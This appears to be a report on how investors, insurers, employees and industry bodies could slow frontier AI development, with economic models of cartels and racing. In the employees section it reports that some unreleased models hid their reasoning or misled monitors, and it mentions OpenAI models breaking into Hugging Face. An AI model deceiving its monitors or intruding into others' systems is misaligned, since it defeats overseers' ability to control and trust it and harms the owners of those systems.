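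SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, tried to stop Anthropic's share sale. Its *Artificial Intelligence* lists letters of 21 October urging three of Anthropic's banks, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, to postpone the sale. The group also warned prospective investors on 10 November. The banks went ahead, and other buyers took more shares than Anthropic had first offered, as Berk and van Binsbergen's reasoning would predict.

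### Shareholder proposals

American shareholders who meet certain conditions can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The best-known result on AI is from Apple, which is not a frontier developer. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) says that in 2024 more than 36% of votes there supported a request for a report on how the company uses AI. The most popular proposal in 2025 was about the data Apple gathers for AI. No AI proposal reached the ballot in 2026.

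Support elsewhere has been lower. Proposals for reports on AI and misinformation won about a fifth of the vote at Microsoft in 2023 and somewhat less at Alphabet and Meta in 2024. A 2024 proposal at Amazon for a board committee on AI won about a tenth. The Alphabet and Meta results understate how worried outside investors were. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal that gets 17% in total, about 42% of the other votes were in favor. That is a larger share than at Apple, but management is sure to win however the other shareholders vote.

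Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, so a majority of outside investors could win a vote there. Both also supply computing to frontier developers, so their shareholders could ask them to set safety conditions for their largest cloud customers. That might have more effect than another request for a report.

The number of shareholder proposals on all subjects fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Only about 7% of those that went to a vote won a majority, half the previous year's rate, and most of these concerned corporate governance. No environmental proposal won a majority in either year.

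A change at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, partly explains this. A company that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot used to ask the SEC's staff whether they agreed that it had legal grounds to do so. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering nearly all such requests for the season, citing limited resources after a government shutdown. Companies do not appear to have excluded proposals at a much higher rate, but without the staff's review, a shareholder who objects may have to go to court. Grogan-Fenn reports that several proposals at Apple were dropped after the company said it meant to exclude them, including one on AI's effect on its energy use. At least one other was dropped because the company made a concession.

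The SEC has also discouraged large funds from speaking to companies in private. Under an interpretation it issued in February 2025, a big investor that presses management too hard may have to file a much longer disclosure form instead of a short one. Many index funds changed how they talk to companies in response. The SEC is now preparing to hand oversight of shareholder proposals to the states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom", because states that want to attract companies have a reason to make proposals difficult.

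SOC Investment Group has nevertheless filed proposals for 2027 asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose how much revenue they earn from AI and how much they would need for a competitive return on what they have spent. The proposals are not about safety, but they could slow AI development a little, because a company that disclosed a poor return on its data centres would find it harder to justify building more.

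### Investors who want more AI

The investors who press companies hardest about AI mostly want them to use it faster. Activist funds buy a stake in a company and campaign publicly for changes they expect to raise its share price. In early 2026 Starboard Value told the travel site TripAdvisor that its slow pace was "unacceptable". Elliott Management urged the London Stock Exchange Group to explain its AI strategy better. Irenic Capital told Snap, the owner of Snapchat, that AI "can and should replace many existing roles", and a month later Snap said it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI.

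EIN Presswire's *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* (2026) collects these cases and adds a survey of more than 300 institutional investors, who named faster AI-related growth than competitors as the most important reason to invest. The article comes from advisers who help companies deal with activists, so they have an interest in alarming companies. But the campaigns are public, and at least one target, Snap, made the cuts activists demanded, though it may have planned them anyway.

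All three targets are companies that use AI, and none is a frontier developer, so the effect on developers is indirect. When investors push hundreds of companies to adopt AI quickly, developers gain customers who are in a hurry, and a two-month delay costs developers more.

Investors who care about responsible AI are less organised than climate investors. Dan Firger, an adviser on climate finance, argues in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* that most of them are only getting started. They also lack a common measure for identifying careless developers, whereas climate investors can compare companies by their greenhouse gas emissions. Firger also writes that the Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation showed by investing in Anthropic that such money can give investors influence over a developer. That seems too hopeful,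 because Anthropic's voting rules leave even Amazon with little formal power.

### Insurance

An insurer has a financial reason to watch what its customer does. It can regulate a company privately by charging more for risky conduct, excluding some losses, and paying only if the customer took specified precautions. A factory owner who wants cheap fire insurance installs sprinklers and lets an inspector in. An AI developer might similarly have to let outsiders test its models, monitor its agents and report incidents.

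In the example of the two-month tests, insurance could close the gap between the company's loss and everyone else's. The accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and the tests would lower its probability from 1% to 0.5%. An insurer that covered the whole amount would have to charge at least $10 billion without the tests, but could charge about $5 billion with them. The company would save $5 billion on its premium by spending $600 million on testing.

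An insurer must be able to estimate the risk and pay the claim. Some insurers are trying to do this for ordinary AI failures. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty AI tools through a start-up called Armilla, which assesses a model before it is insured. The insurance pays if the model later performs worse than expected. Insurance suits failures such as a chatbot giving customers wrong answers, because the losses are frequent, small and measurable.

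Other insurers have moved away from covering AI risks. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. From January 2026, insurers could also add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the data company Verisk, to their general liability policies. Customers bear any excluded losses themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful. But an insurer has no reason to inspect a risk it has excluded, and an uninsured business may take the risk anyway.

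Insurers are cautious partly because many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million in total, and the number of claims will exceed twenty less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 companies use one model and a single flaw in it harms them all, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion at once. It then needs about $10 billion in reserve, rather than the $200 million that would cover twenty claims, and has to charge customers for holding the extra money.

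A catastrophe caused by AI is harder still to insure. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no such catastrophe. AI models also change within months, so even a good estimate of the risk soon goes out of date. The damage could also exceed everything an insurer owns. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

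A developer that cared only about profit would not buy full cover even if someone offered it. Without insurance, shareholders in the example can lose at most the $100 billion that the company is worth, so a 1% chance of the accident gives them an expected loss of $1 billion. Full cover would cost at least $10 billion, and most of the benefit would go to the victims.

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not fully cover a major reactor accident. In 1957 Congress passed a law that required operators to carry the insurance they could get, promised public money for damage beyond it, and capped the total liability. Congress later replaced most of the public money with a pool that every reactor operator must pay into after a serious accident, whoever caused it. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run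 their plants. Since 1979 the industry has also run its own inspection body, whose ratings affect what operators pay for insurance.

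## Employees and the competition for researchers

Staff at a frontier AI developer have leverage that outsiders lack, though they have seldom used it to slow the company down. Investors and insurers know little more about the company's models than it tells them. Researchers work with those models every day, and the company cannot build its next model without them.

### Where the leverage comes from

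Few people have trained a frontier model, and a company that loses several may need months to replace them. They often move to a competitor, which gains their expertise. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks.

Employees also learn about problems long before outsiders do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of these models hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and several employees feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic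 said that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The congressman Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Outsiders cannot check these anonymous accounts or tell how many colleagues agree.

### What weakens it

Researchers receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, only after a set time. They can demand most precautions at little cost to themselves, but a long slowdown could cost them a lot. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million of shares in the $100 billion company from the earlier example. The two months of testing would cost the company $60 million, and her part of the loss would be $3,000. A long slowdown that cut the company's value by a third would cost her about $1.7 million.

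Confidentiality terms in employment contracts forbid staff to reveal most of what they know. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

A company can replace most of its staff more easily than its best researchers. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract.

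**Selection.** When the most worried people leave, the average employee who remains is less worried. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes a related problem at Anthropic, where he led a research infrastructure team until about the end of August. Employees who believe that Anthropic is the most responsible developer have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can use that reason to justify compromises on safety. He writes that few people leave, and that he saw the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left. This is one man's account, and people who quit also have a reason to believe they were right to. But it would explain how a company can keep accelerating AI development even though its employees are sincerely worried.

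### Four attempts

| Case | Demand | Support | Response | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | More than 3,000 Google employees; about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons | Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Reinstate him and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees | He returned within five days; three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board | He still runs OpenAI |
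| Right to warn, 2024 | End gag terms and let staff raise concerns outside the company | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | OpenAI had just dropped its gag terms; Anthropic gave up similar ones | California law now protects some disclosures |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | American support for tools to control the pace of AI | 1,134 employees at launch | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it | Voluntary steps by both companies, but no sign of the government effort |

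Fewer than one in twenty Google employees signed the letter against Project Maven. They succeeded partly because Google gave up little. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, less than an hour's revenue for Google's parent company, though managers hoped it would lead to much larger ones. Google's new principles also allowed other military work, so staff did not get the complete ban they had asked for.

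Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. When Google removed it, two of its leaders cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead. OpenAI had dropped its own blanket ban on military use a year earlier, and Meta and Anthropic had since made their models available for American defence work, so keeping the pledge would have meant giving up business that Google's rivals no longer refused. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter against military contracts in 2024, without visible effect.

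### Bringing back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power researchers have when nearly all of them act together. Three days after the board dismissed Altman, the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Their departure would have left the board in control of a company with almost no employees.

The staff used this power against the board, whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission before profit. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, might have collapsed. But they were not simply opposing caution, since the board had explained itself badly and an outside law firm later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

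Researchers who wanted to slow AI development would find it harder to make the same threat. Microsoft was willing to hire the whole staff because they would go on building advanced AI. A rival would gladly hire people who left in protest at the pace of development, but it would have little reason to hire them to develop AI more slowly.

### The right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI released former employees from the terms within about a week of the report.

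The following month, 13 current and former employees asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away shares;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

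This was the smallest of the four groups, but its results have lasted well. That July, Anthropic said it would not enforce similar terms in some of its own agreements. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. No frontier developer appears to have accepted the commitment on going public, and companies gave up little by making the changes they did.

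### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

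The signatories asked only that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask the government to slow anything yet, and they asked nothing of their own employers. News reports sometimes got the request wrong. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that they had urged the government to slow AI development, while The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

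The letter's modest wording helps explain why so many people signed. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was needed now or on how bad the dangers were. Wording that almost everyone can accept also commits the signatories to little. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and "slightly vague", perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

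One signatory, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would also like developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. He valued the letter for creating "common knowledge". A researcher who would support a slowdown only alongside several hundred colleagues needs to know that they exist, and she can learn this from a public list of names.

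The signatories included Dario Amodei and other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta AI, so it is misleading to treat the letter as staff pressing their managers. The companies gave up nothing by endorsing it. OpenAI agreed that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold's report appeared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies shared a belief that no developer could risk slowing down alone.

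The request to the government has had little success. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and the White House accord deals with companies' internal controls rather than their pace. By early December his administration did not appear to have started work on the tools the signatories wanted.

The companies have done more, though the letter did not ask them to. Both let outside evaluators in, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Anthropic also moved staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, according to Mynavi News. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

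OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses when its chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on development. Perplexity loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it usually falls as training makes the model more capable. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, since developers guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. He also warns that the figures are a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its competitive position.

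In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction but wants much more. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years.

The letter's contribution to these steps is hard to judge. The people who took them had signed it, but they already held these views, and the break-in at Hugging Face was by itself a strong reason to act. At Meta, a rough comparison, the AI chief scientist also signed, but the company does not appear to have let in such evaluators or backed a slowdown. The letter seems to have mattered most where the leadership already agreed with it.

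### What resignations have changed

Outsiders learn most from a resignation when leaving costs the employee a lot of money. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before his first shares would have vested. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Zvi noted that he pledged in November to donate his equity.

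Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He thought its safety efforts were sincere, and told Mills he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. He objected to the race between AI companies, which he thought would force any of them to cut corners on safety. Moving to a more careful developer could not solve that problem, so he left and appealed to the public.

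Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

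Within days, Amodei published his call for pacing and Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused OpenAI's delay or only prompted the company to announce a delay it had already planned. By Altman's account, OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, so the resignation probably affected the timing of the companies' announcements more than their decisions.

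A company can also try to reinterpret a departure. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, complains that Amodei told a television interviewer that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. The 2024 campaign made a practical difference here, because under OpenAI's old exit terms a former employee who held shares in the company could have risked losing them by criticising it as Coxon did.

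Earlier departures had mixed results. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had led the company's team for controlling superhuman AI, and both left in the same week. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but dissolved the team after they left. Later that month the board created a safety committee, which can now delay a release. OpenAI may have created the committee partly to answer the criticism, but by then it had lost two of the people best able to argue for caution internally. At Anthropic, a safety researcher who left early in 2026 to take up poetry warned that the world was in danger, but no policy change is known to have followed.

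In his thread, translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. Those researchers do not appear to have jointly threatened to leave unless their company slows down, which is the strongest demand they could make.

### If AI does the research

Researchers may not keep this bargaining power for long, because AI is doing more of their work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had produced more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have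 an automated researcher by March 2028.

These figures come from companies measuring their own work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Writing most of the code is also different from deciding what to build. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed human help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had first worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that judgement is harder to automate than programming.

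AI's effect on researchers' power over their company depends on whether it replaces them or they are still needed to direct the work. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers walk out. Without AI, the company loses about 10% of its research. If AI does half the research with no human help, the company loses only 5%. But if every project still needs a person to direct it, the company again loses 10%, which is twice as much research as before if AI has doubled each person's output. Partial automation can therefore give the remaining researchers more power, while full automation would take most of it away. The published figures look more like partial automation.

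Automation could also leave fewer potential whistleblowers, since five people directing agents might replace a team of 50. Those five are likely to be senior, with large shareholdings. Outside evaluators could partly make up for this if companies let them see how the agents work.

Safety researchers may be harder to replace with AI than their colleagues. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. But a company in a hurry could lose its safety staff and still train a more capable model, so being hard to replace would help these researchers only if the company considered their work essential.

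Forecasters disagree about how long researchers will remain hard to replace. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, now has a baseline scenario in which AI begins to improve itself explosively in 2027. Mowshowitz takes that possibility seriously but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much. If researchers become easier to replace, their petitions will have less influence, but legal protections they win beforehand, such as those in SB 53, will still apply.

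## What changes when there are only a few firms

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the government's help because their companies believed none of them could risk slowing down alone. With so few companies, they might be able to slow down together. Five chief executives can meet in one room, and a modest number of evaluators could watch all five companies.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. When a benefit goes to everyone, each member is tempted to free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. In a small group, each member's share of the benefit is larger. Suppose $1 billion of safety research would save the industry $3 billion. If there were five equal firms, each would get back only $600 million and would rather leave the work to someone else.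 If there were two, each would get back $1.5 billion, so either would pay for the research by itself.

In a small industry, a company does more damage by breaking an agreement. If one of 100 equal firms breaks it, 99% of the industry still keeps it, but if one of five does, a fifth of the industry is racing ahead and the other four firms have good reason to worry about losing customers to the defector.

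### When restraint pays

Economists have studied this problem mostly in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but are each tempted to undercut the rest. Developers that agree to go slowly are similarly tempted to go faster than the others.

Suppose *n* equal firms share a market that yields a profit of 1 in each period. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole market until the others find out and stop restraining themselves too. Competition then reduces everyone's profit to zero. Let *w* be the weight a firm gives to a dollar of profit in the next period, compared with a dollar now.

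A firm that keeps the agreement earns 1/*n* in every period, which is worth (1/*n*) / (1 − *w*) in total. If the others catch a defector after one period, it earns 1 and then nothing. Keeping the agreement therefore pays when

***w* ≥ 1 − 1/*n***

If detection takes *k* periods, the defector earns 1 in each of them, which is worth (1 − *w*ᵏ) / (1 − *w*). The condition becomes

***w*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n***

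The table shows the lowest weight at which restraint holds.

| Number of firms | Caught after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Restraint is easier with fewer firms because each already has a larger share of the profits it could gain by defecting. Detecting defection quickly also helps a great deal. To sustain restraint, ten firms that catch a defector after one period must place about the same weight on future profits as three firms that take four periods.

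The weight a firm gives to future profits depends on its patience and on how long it expects the competition to last. Suppose there are five developers, and each values a dollar next quarter at 98 cents. If the race might end during the quarter, leaving no later profits to protect, the weight is 0.98 multiplied by the chance that the race continues. If it takes one quarter to detect a developer that abandons restraint, restraint survives as long as the developers think the chance of the race ending is no more than about 56% a year. If detection takes a year, that limit falls to about 13% a year.

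A company that expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027 therefore has little reason to hold back to protect its 2028 profits. The calculation understates the incentive to defect, because it leaves out any extra gain from winning the race.

Firms also rarely have equal market shares, and those with the smallest shares are the hardest to keep in an agreement. When detection takes one period, a firm with a share *s* of the market needs a weight of at least 1 − *s*, so one with 40% needs 0.6 and one with 5% needs 0.95.

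The threat of renewed competition deters firms from defecting only if that competition would reduce their profits. If five firms each kept half their profits after the agreement collapsed, the weight they would need to place on future profits would rise from 0.80 to 0.89. If racing were as profitable as restraint, no weight below 1 would be enough. This is a serious problem for AI because much of the damage from a renewed race would fall on people outside the companies.

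Firms can also mistake luck for cheating. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that when cartel members cannot observe one another's sales, they sometimes have to start a price war even though nobody has cheated, because otherwise any member that cheated could blame a weak market. If a developer in a pacing agreement released a surprisingly capable model, its rivals would want to know whether it had broken the limits or found a better method, and evaluators inside the company could tell them.

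### A race with one winner

Restraint is possible in the cartel model because the firms compete repeatedly. But *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race that happens only once.

Several teams try to build a transformative AI system first. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70% chance of being safe and otherwise causes a disaster.

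A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, all of them choose the safety level

***s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)**

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The formula gives the level at which the gain and the loss are equal.

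With *μ* at 2 and full enmity, two teams choose complete safety, but the risk of disaster is 33% with three teams and 60% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk with five teams to 20%. A larger *μ* also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race more often than recklessness does.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Keeping this promise would reduce both the number of competitors and the hostility between them, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival qualified.

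Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when every team knows all the others' skills, because a leader who is barely ahead has to give up nearly all its safety to stay in front. With five teams, full enmity and *μ* at 2, the average risk rises from 60% to about 67%.

In the cartel model, by contrast, information makes restraint easier. The two results concern different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is following its safety rules makes it easier for a developer to follow its own, while knowing that the rival is only two weeks behind gives it a reason to hurry. Evaluators could in principle report whether developers follow their rules without publishing a ranking of unreleased models. By this reasoning, OpenAI's publication of its perplexity losses is riskier, although developers would need a measure like this to agree on limits.

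The race model does not let teams make agreements, learn from small accidents or punish one another. It also assumes a single winner, but Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that a small lead may not be decisive. The model is best read as a warning about what happens when the leading companies believe the race will have one winner, whether or not it does.

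### Pledges with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can first make a binding agreement.

Two developers race over many rounds towards a large prize. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. A disaster may then strike a winner who skipped them and destroy everything it has gained. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the probability of this disaster:

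- Below about 33%, the pair does better by taking the risk, and both do.
- Between about 33% and 78%, the pair would do better by being safe, but competition pushes both towards taking the risk.
- Above about 78%, the danger is so great that both choose safety without any outside pressure.

The boundaries come from comparing the expected gains from safe and unsafe development. Two unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do at least as well if they keep their gains at least two thirds of the time. A developer who is unsafe against a safe rival also takes the whole prize instead of half, so it is still tempted to be unsafe at much higher levels of risk.

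A rule that punished every risk-taker would help in the middle range but do harm in the low one, where the model treats speed as beneficial. Regulators seldom know in advance which range a new technology is in. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge safety before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that breaks it is punished, by being slowed down. A rival that carries out the punishment also loses some speed, but an outside institution can do it instead.

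The researchers simulated a population of 100 players, who tended to copy whoever was doing better. Some pledged honestly, some pledged and cheated, and others refused to pledge. In the simulated short race, pledges with penalties led to good outcomes at every level of risk, and at middle levels of risk they produced more safety than punishment alone.

The honest players' pledges are conditional. If the rival refuses to sign, most of them take risks too, so the rival gains no advantage over them by refusing. Anthropic similarly makes some of the promises in its current safety framework depend on what rivals do, but nobody can punish a rival that breaks its word.

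In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so "good" here leaves out the public's losses. If those losses counted as well, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk, and letting developers opt out would look less attractive. A pledge between two players also avoids the problem of a third who refuses to join. In reality, an AI company has few lawful ways to slow a rival down, short of persuading chipmakers or cloud companies to ration the rival's computing power.

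### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two American industries tried to regulate themselves after terrible accidents, but only one enforced its promises with inspections and real penalties from the start.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspection body whose ratings affect their insurance premiums. Every operator joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because an accident at any plant could have turned the public against every operator.

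INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other companies to inspect each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. They check equipment and documents and watch people work. INPO then grades each plant. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president would go through the grades in front of the industry's chief executives, so those who ran the worst plants had to face their peers. The public does not see the grades, which encourages frankness but means outsiders have to trust the institute.

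This pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner didn't fix the problems. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO needed the regulator behind it, because the regulator could take away an operator's right to run its reactor if the operator ignored its peers.

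The average American reactor had several automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the regulator had also tightened its rules after the accident, and everyone had more experience. The two layers of inspection still didn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

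The chemical industry's crisis came in December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme with codes for activities such as preventing pollution, moving chemicals safely and talking to neighbours. Members reported their own progress. At first no outsider checked it, and the association did not expel members for falling behind.

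Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases from thousands of plants between 1987 and 1996, and adjusted for size and type of business. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and there were signs that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox inferred that some companies joined for the reputation and left the work of cutting pollution to others.

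Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both published in 2013, found a more mixed record. In one, members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme. In the other, membership substantially reduced accidents. The difference makes sense if members acted where they had a common interest. An explosion damages a company's own plant and the whole industry's reputation, while a slow leak mostly harms the neighbours. From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

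AI developers resemble both industries. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would hurt all of them, as Three Mile Island hurt every reactor owner, so they have a common interest in preventing accidents. But American electric utilities in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so they could teach each other to run reactors well without losing customers. AI developers compete with each other, and Anthropic could lose customers by teaching OpenAI to train a model well.

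### The Frontier Model Forum and the planned authority

The AI industry already has a body for sharing safety practices, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it in July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined the next year, but xAI was not among these six members. According to CNN (2023), the founders wanted the forum to develop best practices, promote research into AI risks and share information with governments and the public, at a time when American and European lawmakers were about to push for binding rules. Confino (2023) described it as a trade organisation.

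The forum publishes technical reports and has helped fund safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. That is useful, but the forum does not inspect or punish its members, so its design is closer to that of the early Responsible Care than to that of INPO.

Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger arrangement in July 2026, in which an American body would test advanced models before release. Industry would pay for it, the government would oversee it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine or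 expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it.

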